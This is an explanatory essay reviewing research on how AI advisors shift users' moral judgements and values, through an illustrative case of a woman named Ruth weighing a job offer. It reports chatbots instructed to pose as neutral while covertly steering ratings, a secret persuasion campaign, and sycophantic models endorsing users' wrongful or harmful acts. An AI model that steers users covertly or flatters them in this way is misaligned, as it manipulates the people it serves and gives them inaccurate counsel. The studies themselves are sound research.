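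Wolff's fourth experiment is closer to Ruth's situation, because participants decided, received advice and then decided again. They changed their minds more often when the advice opposed their first decision. Those who had chosen to sacrifice someone were much more likely to reverse after deontological advice than those who had refused were after utilitarian advice. Even people who kept their original choice moved their ratings towards the advice. Wolff's explanation is that advice works best when it agrees with a widely shared norm, because such advice gives people a respectable reason to change. In everyday dilemmas, though, selfish advice also worked, so advice can change decisions without the support of such a norm.

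### How stable the advisor's own verdict is

The 2022 version of ChatGPT changed its verdict when a question was reworded. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar weaknesses in four more recent models: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study simulated 48,000 conversations in which a scripted user asked for advice on one of 200 dilemmas and raised one consideration for an act and one against. Another model scored each reply from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to +1 ("definitely do it"), and its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

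The models ignored irrelevant additions, such as remarks about the weather, and mostly revised their advice when the user added a relevant fact. But swapping the order of the two considerations reversed the recommendation for or against the act in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the considerations across two messages reversed it in 10 to 24%. The order mattered mainly when the considerations came in separate messages, and the models tended to favour whichever came last. If Ruth mentions the salary first and her partner's objections in her next message, she may get different advice than if she had started with the objections.

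When the simulated users stated their own view at the start, the GPT and Gemini models shifted towards it by an average of 2 to 6.5% of the scale, while Claude showed no significant shift.

Some of these reversals are less alarming than they look, because Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a small change in weighting can change the verdict. They also used only one random seed per model, and a model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. But random variation wouldn't consistently favour the last consideration. A user who treats the advisor's verdict as a settled judgement would be giving it too much weight.

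Greater consistency would bring a different problem, because a consistent advisor pushes all users in the same direction. When an erratic advisor pushes users in different directions, some of its influence cancels out across the population. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* presents evidence that ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known dilemmas in ethics became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

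### A chatbot that posed as neutral

In the experiments with written advice, participants knew what the advisor recommended. Teng and colleagues tested a chatbot that hid its aim. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong (average age 23) rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler and a judge taking a case in which a friend is the defendant. After rating each act, participants spoke for five minutes with a chatbot, which replied in writing, and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were about something unrelated.

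In their instructions, the developers described the first chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" but told it to move the user's rating without revealing the direction. If the user had rated an act above 5, the chatbot asked about excuses, such as pressure on the person or harm that could be undone. If the user had rated it below 5, the chatbot asked about victims and duties. For ratings of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It did much of its steering through questions, so an advisor that mostly asks questions isn't necessarily neutral.

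Forty-seven participants rated the acts again about two weeks later. Their average ratings moved as follows:

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Steered towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence, but that doesn't follow. A person can like an advisor and still notice its influence, and participants never answered a direct question about whether the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

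The sample was small and young, and the design makes it hard to tell what caused the change. The chatbot nearly always steered towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would also move ratings that way. The unrelated chats are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle on average. They also gave participants no time to reflect on the act, and reflection alone might have softened an extreme verdict. Choosing at random which way the chatbot steered on each act would have dealt with both problems.

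The supplementary analysis partly addresses the first concern by comparing acts that began with similar ratings. Within the session, high and low ratings changed only when the chatbot had discussed the act, which is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly, while ratings of acts on which the chatbot had urged leniency stayed about level. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion persisted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings must have narrowed, so some of the chatbot's apparent effect at two weeks would have happened anyway. They compare the first rating with the second, and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, which is needed to show how much of the effect remained.

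The paper's largest effect size also needs correcting. For the group steered towards strictness, the abstract gives d = 2.069 at follow-up and the text gives 2.269. Neither is plausible. The average rating rose by 4.673 − 3.192 = 1.481 points among 26 people, and with an effect as large as d = 2.269, the probability of seeing such a rise by chance would be far below the 0.008 that the paper reports. The figures make sense if 2.269 is the standard deviation of the individual changes, by which the average change should have been divided:

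d = 1.481 ÷ 2.269 = 0.65

This reproduces the reported probability of 0.008, while using 2.069 gives about 0.004, so the figure in the abstract is probably a misprint. The same correction for the ratings right after the chat gives 1.250 ÷ 1.576 = 0.79. The corrected effect sizes for the changes in immorality ratings are about 0.5 to 0.8, which is still medium to large. But the abstract's claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks loses most of its support, because the effect size in this group fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

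### Eight weeks of covert argument

A much larger experiment found far less covert influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instructions limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

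The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 percentage point (too small to distinguish from zero) and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues also chose the direction of argument based on each participant's earlier answers, but they scored the comparison groups by the same rule, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference.

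The covert effect was weak partly because many participants rarely or never encountered the argument. Although the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of the covert group never encountered it. Participants whom the chatbot steered towards basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, while those whom it steered away had 1.8. But limited exposure explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among participants who did encounter the argument. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

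When asked directly, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to keep using it. After the open conversation, the difference in perceived intent to persuade was 1.55 standard deviations. So people clearly recognized the open attempt, but it still persuaded them.

### Why the results differ

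It would be a mistake to conclude from the 1 and 21 points that concealment makes persuasion weak. The covert and open conditions differed in length, focus and timing as well as in openness. The chatbot in Hong Kong hid its aim too, but it had five minutes on a single topic, which makes it more like the open conversation than the covert campaign. The movements, expressed as a share of each scale's range, fit this reading:

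| Condition | Aim | Focus of the conversation | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, towards strictness | Hidden | Entirely on the topic | 16% of the range |
| Teng and colleagues, towards leniency | Hidden | Entirely on the topic | 6% |
| Velez and colleagues, single conversation | Open | Entirely on the topic | 12% |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks | Hidden | A passing mention | 1% |

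The comparison is rough, since the questions and the people differed, and only Velez and colleagues subtracted the change in a control group. Still, whether the conversation is devoted to the topic seems to matter more than whether the advisor hides its aim.

This limits how much the eight-week result should reassure users of AI advisors. A company that wanted to promote basic income would have to wait for its users to bring up money or work. But Ruth brings up the job herself and discusses it for several evenings, so an advisor with a hidden preference would have enough chances to influence her. The result is more reassuring about topics she never raises.

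The studies also measured effects at different times. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards and cancelled a later survey that would have shown whether it lasted. In an earlier trial on the same service, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, about three fifths of its original size. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, another experiment with personalised conversations, also found effects lasting up to 21 days. It is therefore credible that some of the effect lasts a few weeks, even though the evidence from Hong Kong is shaky.

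That last experiment found that a chatbot could lower people's confidence in their political beliefs, but found no evidence that it could raise their confidence. Teng et al. and Velez et al. almost always had their chatbots argue against the participant's starting position, so their results don't show whether an advisor can make someone's view more extreme.

### Opinions, judgements and values

None of these experiments measured values. An opinion on basic income is an attitude to a policy, and it was easy to influence because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans hold settled views. A rating of how wrong it is for a teacher to hit a pupil with a ruler is a single moral judgement. It is closer to a person's values, but it also depends on beliefs about how much the ruler hurts and what the teacher was trying to do.

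Teng and colleagues describe their result as a change in "moral values", but several of their findings suggest a narrower change. The same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, which is hard to explain by a change in any one general goal. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently. Someone who had come to care more about fairness would presumably want a harsher punishment for a judge who favours a friend, as well as give the judge a worse rating.

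These limits don't show that values are safe from this kind of advice. Bardi and Goodwin expect lasting value change to need repeated pressure in the same direction, and two or three passing mentions in eight weeks are hardly that. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, leaves open whether repeated advice leads people to adopt the advisor's moral outlook. To find out, researchers could have an advisor argue from one value, such as loyalty, across many unrelated decisions over several months. They would then need to measure participants' value priorities and their judgements of cases the advisor never discussed.

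## When the advisor takes no side

The advisors described so far all pushed for a conclusion, openly or covertly. An advisor that declines to recommend anything may still influence the user's values. If Ruth asks only what she should weigh before deciding about the job, the advisor has to choose which considerations to include, in what order, how much space to give each one and how to word it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of an AI writing assistant, notes that any assistant has to choose which framings, examples or arguments to present.

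Each of these choices can favour one side. The advisor might list salary, seniority and future prospects as three separate points and "your relationship" as one. Nothing on the list is false, but three of its four points favour moving. If Ruth's partner comes last, after a page about her career, she may start to see him as an obstacle to the move. If the advisor calls the job an "opportunity" and staying a "compromise", she may start to think in those terms. Giving both sides equal space wouldn't solve the problem, because the advisor would still have to choose which considerations to include.

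Emphasis alone can change what people do. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes research in which customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The chatbot's task was only to summarize, but its summaries were more positive than the reviews.

Questions can also carry emphasis, as in the experiment by Teng and colleagues, where the researchers chose its direction. Rahman and colleagues tested whether an advisor steers people when nobody has chosen a direction.

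### The thinking-partner experiment

The 200 participants, all adults in the United States, each worked through three dilemmas. Rahman and colleagues took these from real Reddit posts that set the poster's own interests against those of other people:

- One poster had an offer of a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but had a partner who liked the city where they lived.
- An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.
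- A 23-year-old had signed a tenancy agreement two hours from home, but paid half the household's rent and did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

After reading each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice to the poster and then filled in a short values questionnaire. They had no AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups, which used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a fixed text. The researchers also varied the order of the dilemmas so that each one appeared at every stage.

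Participants who chatted began by sending the same prewritten message, which asked for the main things to consider. They then typed freely until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The instructions to the model named no values. They made it a "thinking partner" and barred it from arguing for any values, recommending an action or settling the dilemma. The control group read about 350 words that the same three models had helped to write, under the same label, but couldn't reply.

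### A brief shift towards personal focus

The main outcome was the personal-minus-social score, which compares the average rating of seven personal portraits with that of ten social ones. Suppose an invented participant, Daniel, gives the seven personal portraits ratings that add up to 27 and the ten social ones ratings that add up to 43:

27 ÷ 7 − 43 ÷ 10 = 3.86 − 4.30 = −0.44

Daniel leans slightly towards the social side, as participants did on average at the start. After a chat, he fills in the next questionnaire and rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one step higher, leaving his other answers unchanged. His personal ratings now add up to 30, and his score is 30 ÷ 7 − 4.30 = −0.01. This rise of 0.43 points is as large as the average effect of ChatGPT.

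| Model | Shift towards personal focus, compared with the fixed text | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the shift divided by 0.84, the standard deviation of the starting scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, this shift would raise the share of people who rate personal values above social ones from about a third to about half.

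The differences between the models could be due to chance. Most of the change was in self-enhancement. Participants gave more weight to getting ahead, while their raw ratings of self-transcendence, or concern for other people, hardly changed.

By the end of the third dilemma, the gaps between the chat groups and the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues compare the effect to a magnet that briefly deflects a compass. But about a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose score rose by another 0.11 points while the chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The new dilemma may also have distracted participants from the earlier conversation, so the shift in priorities might have lasted longer in people who did not face another dilemma.

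At this later stage, but not before, people who had chatted varied less than the control group in how sharply they ranked some values above others, though not in which values they put first. This was partly because the control group had become more varied, and it is hard to say what the difference means for anyone's decisions.

### What participants noticed and what they wrote

Participants' opinions of the model did little to predict how much it influenced them. Their ratings on seven measures, including trust, likeability and the quality of its answers, together explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people moved, which could be due to chance. With 150 people and a fairly noisy measure of individual change, the study could have missed a modest link.

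Participants also reused words from their conversations in the advice they wrote. The content words in their advice overlapped with their own chat by about 5 to 7 percentage points more than with another participant's. The longest run shared with the chat averaged about one and a half content words, so they weren't copying whole sentences. The advice didn't become more alike across participants, because each person borrowed from a different conversation.

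This would make the steering hard for an outsider to spot. The 150 pieces of advice would look varied to a reader, even though their writers had, on average, shifted in the same direction. But people who borrowed more wording didn't shift more, so the borrowing may not have caused the shift.

### Conversation or content?

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on their own leanings. Earlier research has found that commercial models favour the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy societies, which give relatively more weight to autonomy and achievement. The three models also moved people in nearly the same direction on Schwartz's circle (within about 10 degrees). This is consistent with the explanation, but anything else the three chat groups had in common could also account for it. The analysis compared the wording of the chats with that of the advice, and didn't measure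 how much space the models gave to each value.

All the chat groups also spent longer on the dilemma and had to put their own thoughts into words, either of which might shift priorities without any advisor. They may also have come to sympathize more with the posters. The 18-year-old, for example, wrote in the first person about the career he wanted, and a reader who spends longer with his account may want him to have it. A conversation with a friend, or ten minutes of writing alone, might therefore produce the same shift.

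The content also differed, since the fixed text could only repeat what was in the post, while a live model could raise something new, such as whether the poster would later regret staying. The amount of AI text doesn't seem to explain the effect. Claude's first replies had a median of 191 words and Gemini's had 87, but people who received more words didn't shift their views further.

A future experiment could include a group that reads another participant's chat transcript, as well as one that writes about the dilemma alone. If the readers changed their views as much as the people who chatted, the likely cause would be what the models wrote.

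The dilemmas in the experiment also belonged to strangers. Ruth has thought about her own decision for weeks and will have to live with it, so ten minutes of conversation might influence her less. But she would probably talk for longer, reveal more and come back the next evening. The experiment can't show which of these matters more.

Another gap is that Rahman and colleagues collected 600 pieces of advice but didn't score which side each one favoured. They therefore can't show that participants whose priorities had shifted were any more likely to tell the first poster to take the job. Scoring those texts would be an easy and useful next step, because a change in questionnaire answers would be much less worrying if it didn't affect the advice people gave.

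### Other chatbots without a side

Rahman and colleagues chose their strict instructions partly because an earlier study had reported that a model told to stay neutral still moved people's preferences. In that study, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people in the United States rated their preferred level of defence spending from 1 (a substantial cut) to 8 (a substantial increase), exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, and then rated their preferred level again. The researchers told one chatbot to argue for a cut, another to argue for an increase, and a third to ask balanced questions and avoid persuading anyone.

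| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending |
|---|---|
| Argued for a cut | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Argued for an increase | +0.18 |

The neutral chatbot's figure is weak evidence of steering. Its p-value of 0.007 was above the threshold of 0.005 that Wise and colleagues set to allow for multiple tests. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the change might have come from answering the same question twice or from thinking about the budget for a few minutes.

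The published figures also conflict, so at least one of them must be wrong. A breakdown by political group shows that 24 people raised their preference after talking to the neutral chatbot and 17 lowered it. For the average to fall by 0.25, those 17 would have had to drop by more than three points each, and the standard deviation that Wise and colleagues report is too small for that.

The evidence for the 0.63-point gap between the two persuasive chatbots is stronger. Wise and colleagues attribute the gap to how the chatbots framed the same facts, but each chatbot also had instructions to convince the user, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of framing.

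A larger experiment found no sign that models steer people's political positions unless told to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) identified the models that lean furthest left or right on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They then asked 1,523 US adults to support or oppose one proposal on each topic, in most cases after a three-minute conversation with one of these models. When the researchers told the models only to stay on topic and behave naturally, people ended up no closer to the model's leaning (a difference of −0.2 percentage points). This estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided beforehand to count as meaningful. When they told the models to argue their side, the effect was 10.6 percentage points larger.

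This is better evidence than the study of defence spending, and it counts against the idea that a model's leanings automatically shift its users' views. But it doesn't contradict the thinking-partner result. Many Americans have firm views on gun control, and a modest change in priorities will seldom turn support for a proposal into opposition. Comparing left-leaning with right-leaning models would also miss an influence that all models share, which is what Rahman and colleagues think they found. Aldahoul and colleagues did compare each set of models with a baseline group and again found no difference, but some people in that group had also chatted with a model.

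The two experiments suggest that an advisor that takes no side is more likely to affect an open personal decision than a settled political opinion. Nobody has yet tested both in the same experiment.

### Suggestions from a biased writing assistant

Research on writing assistants gives some support to the idea that live exchange adds to an AI's influence. Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University gave people an assistant that completed their sentences and was designed to favour one side of an issue. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual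 punishment.

People who saw such suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote without them. That is nearly 12% of the scale's range, about the same as the effect of Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive conversation. Yet roughly three quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. People's attitudes still shifted when the researchers told them about the bias, both before and after they wrote, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

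This assistant took a side, so the study can't show that a neutral one steers users, but its results help interpret the thinking-partner experiment. People who accepted none of the suggested text also moved towards the assistant's position, so an advisor can influence users even when they don't adopt its wording. Rahman and colleagues note that the interactive assistant also moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text. That makes it more plausible that a live chat has an effect beyond its content. But a suggestion that appears mid-sentence reaches writers as they are working out what to say, and a chat reply may not.

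*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) may explain why so many people thought the suggestions were balanced. Its participants wrote film reviews with an assistant that favoured either praise or criticism. Writers who agreed with the assistant's slant didn't notice it, while those who disagreed usually did. One writer thought the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad. If the same holds for personal advice, Ruth will be least likely to notice a slant towards her career in the weeks when she already favours it.

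### Deciding before the shift fades

How much a fading shift matters depends on when the user decides. Rahman and colleagues point to research showing that the values active at the moment of choice best predict what a person chooses. Ruth will probably sleep on the job offer several times, which gives her usual priorities a chance to return. She is more exposed to the shift in small decisions she makes on the spot, such as whether to take a late call from the new employer during dinner with her partner.

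A decision can also outlast the priorities that led to it. If Ruth accepts the job while she briefly values achievement more, her priorities may be back to normal by morning, but she will still move to a new city and work among ambitious colleagues. Steinert's evidence on migrants suggests that such a change of surroundings can alter values permanently. A temporary shift could therefore have a lasting effect on her values that a questionnaire a few minutes later would not detect.

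Waiting a day before acting on a conversation is an easy precaution, although no one has tested how well it works with AI advice. Another is to write down one's own thoughts before turning to AI, as Naaman does. Advisors that record their users' values need a precaution too. If Ruth's advisor updates its record of her values right after an evening spent discussing salaries and promotion, it may store her shifted priorities as settled ones and base the next evening's advice on them. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring a user's values before the conversation, or again after a delay.

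## When the advisor agrees with the user or decides for them

An advisor can displace a user's values without arguing for anything. If Ruth already leans towards the job, the advisor may just agree with her, and her partner's side of the question gets little attention. She may also hand the judgement over to the advisor by asking what to do, what to tell her partner, or whether she is being selfish. Either way she gets what she asked for, so she has little reason to feel influenced.

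### How often models endorse what users did

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Most earlier tests of it used factual claims, such as a user's belief that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models endorse users' actions. A model can do this while disagreeing with the user, for example by telling someone who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

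Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. An AI judge classified each reply. Among the replies that took a clear side, the researchers calculated how many endorsed the user's action.

| Prompts | Endorsed by models | Endorsed by people |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | about 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
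| 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as deceit or forgery | 47% | not reported |

The paper's main finding is that models endorsed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The 87% in the table is based on the same interpretation (39 + 48).

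Cheng and colleagues chose the Reddit posts because readers had judged against the poster, so people's rate had to be zero, although the result held up against other baselines, such as the judgements of online workers. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. For the harmful acts, the median model's rate was calculated from 1,432 of 6,560 replies, so outright endorsement made up roughly a tenth of all replies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined across model generations but has not disappeared.

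Endorsement can be hard to recognize because models rarely tell users outright that they are right. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had pretended to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

### What endorsement does to a quarrel

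Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight rounds. Participants in all three experiments rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

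| Experiment | In the right (sycophantic minus critical) | Willing to repair (sycophantic minus critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author (801 people) | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

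The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, as one would expect if people hold firmer views about conflicts they have lived through. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic answers, rating their quality 9 to 15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. According to Stanford, they judged the two kinds of model equally objective. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no detectable difference to how much the replies influenced people. Participants trusted replies labeled as AI less than those labeled as human, but the label made no detectable difference to the replies' influence either, so telling people that advice comes from a machine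 would probably not protect them.

One likely mechanism is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. This resembles how an advisor that takes no side can still emphasize some considerations without saying so. An advisor that agrees with Ruth about the job would have little reason to mention what her partner stands to lose.

The experiments can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement. In the live chat, the sycophantic group rated themselves about 5.2 on average for being in the right, and the critical group about 4.2. People who had talked to nobody might also have averaged 5.2, in which case the critical model caused the whole gap by lowering people's ratings. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore leave open whether agreement makes people surer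 than they would have been alone or only leaves them as sure as they were. Even in the second case, someone who came for a second opinion loses out.

The experiments also did not measure values, since feeling in the right about one quarrel is a single moral judgement. But Bardi and Goodwin expect values to change under repeated pressure in the same direction, and a sycophantic advisor could put such pressure on a user who consistently leans one way. If Ruth's leaning changes from evening to evening, the advisor would instead endorse each mood, and she might act on whichever one she was in when the employer rang.

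### Handing over the judgement

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how often people let an AI decide for them. Using Schwartz's concept of values, they treat a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her values, or her actions conflict with those values. The table illustrates each form of disempowerment with Ruth's case and gives Anthropic's figures for how often conversations had the potential for it.

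| Form | How it could happen to Ruth | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted reality | The advisor confirms, on her word alone, that her partner is trying to control her | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgement | It rules that her career should come first, and she adopts the ruling as her own view | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted action | It writes the message announcing her decision, and she sends it although it isn't what she would have said | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

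The rates of severe cases are low partly because the definition is strict. For actions, a user has to hand over many decisions in several areas of life. For value judgements, she has to outsource moral judgement systematically, for instance by trusting only the AI's ethical guidance. Ruth, who asks about one job and one relationship, would probably count as moderate however closely she followed the advice.

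The average over all conversations also understates the rate among people who seek personal advice. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, followed by society and culture and health and wellness, at roughly 5% each.

Claude's value judgements were most often about people's characters. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and in some cases told users to leave them. Users asked directly for these judgements, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely objected to the answer. When the issue was what to do, Claude most often wrote complete scripts. One group of users had it compose romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including which emojis to use and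 how many hours to wait before sending.

Anthropic stresses that these users were not passively manipulated, because they sought the answers Claude gave them. This is close to Lang's value hijacking, which can happen without manipulation. The user's request explains why the advisor made the judgement for her, but it doesn't bring that judgement any closer to her values.

### Why the study counts potential harm

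The authenticity of a value judgement depends on what the person valued beforehand, which a transcript seldom shows. Sharma and colleagues compare the problem to a doctor's relationship with a patient. The doctor controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This creates a potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient is worse off depends on how the doctor uses that control. Similarly, a message that Claude drafted may still express exactly what the sender meant.

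The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not check what users did next. They found signs of actual harm, such as regret or acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations for distorted reality and 0.018% for distorted action.

In one cluster of about 50 cases, people had sent love interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and some described the exchange as playing someone else's game. These phrases may not be anyone's exact words, because they come from summaries that an AI model wrote to protect users' privacy. These users objected both that the message had gone badly and that it hadn't come from them.

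The week's conversations contained no detected case of actual value judgement distortion. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a person whose priorities have changed has no specific event to point to, such as sending a message she regrets. Sharma and colleagues compare this change to losing oneself in a relationship and realizing it only years later.

### How many people follow the advice

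Following people after the chat ends gives a better idea of what they do with advice. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the British population. Each chose a topic from health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups. In eight, participants spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o, under instructions that varied by group. In the ninth, they chatted with it about a hobby or interest.

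Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to those who had talked about a hobby, and 59.5% of them reported following its advice. The rate stayed above 60% even when an AI judge rated the advised step as consequential, hard to reverse or slow to carry out. However, most participants had brought fairly low-stakes problems.

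Participants reported their own compliance, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The high figure in the hobby group suggests either this or that much of the advice was easy to follow. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people found an AI's advice far more convincing than a human's, yet their binding donations did not differ detectably. The 75.6% also includes people who already intended to do what the chatbot suggested. Users who follow advice hand over their judgement only if they would otherwise have decided differently or weighed the matter themselves, and the follow-up could not identify those users.

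When GPT-4o had participants' personal details and questionnaire answers, the share of participants who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but an advisor that remembers hundreds of conversations would know far more about its users. Lang's interference problem, in which users defer to an advisor because it seems to know them, would produce such a rise, but so would better-fitting advice.

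Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over casual conversation. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice were more likely to say that it had made them feel better, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues also found no sign that people were worse off, but they filtered out potentially harmful replies and studied only a single conversation, so the result is weak evidence that consulting an advisor every day is safe.

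### Approval now, regret later

Developers have a commercial reason to keep advisors agreeable, since people return to them. Training can push in the same direction even if no one intends it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, the process runs as follows:

1. A model writes several answers to a request, and people indicate which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences as a score.
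3. They adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while keeping it fairly close to its starting point.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a mild preference among raters can grow in the third step. Suppose that people prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that challenges her 60% of the time. The usual statistical model turns this into a gap in score:

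gap = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

In an idealized version of the training, the odds of an agreeing answer then change as follows, where β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap) = old odds × 1.5^β

In this invented example, a slight preference among raters for agreement can make the model agree much more often. If the model originally agreed half the time, it will agree 60% of the time at β = 1, 77% at β = 3 and 88% at β = 5. The example assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all challenging answers get another.

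The timing of ratings makes the problem worse. Ruth can approve of a well-written message to her partner as soon as she reads it. If the message damages the relationship, she finds out days later, when her rating is already in the training data. The reward therefore reflects her approval but usually not her regret, so answers that please at first and disappoint later can score as well as good ones.

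But optimizing for approval can also make a model more willing to correct people. Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or disputed the model's reply. For each prompt, they had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. However, raters can prefer the correct answer to a factual question. Ruth's question has no correct answer that they could check, so agreement may influence their ratings more.

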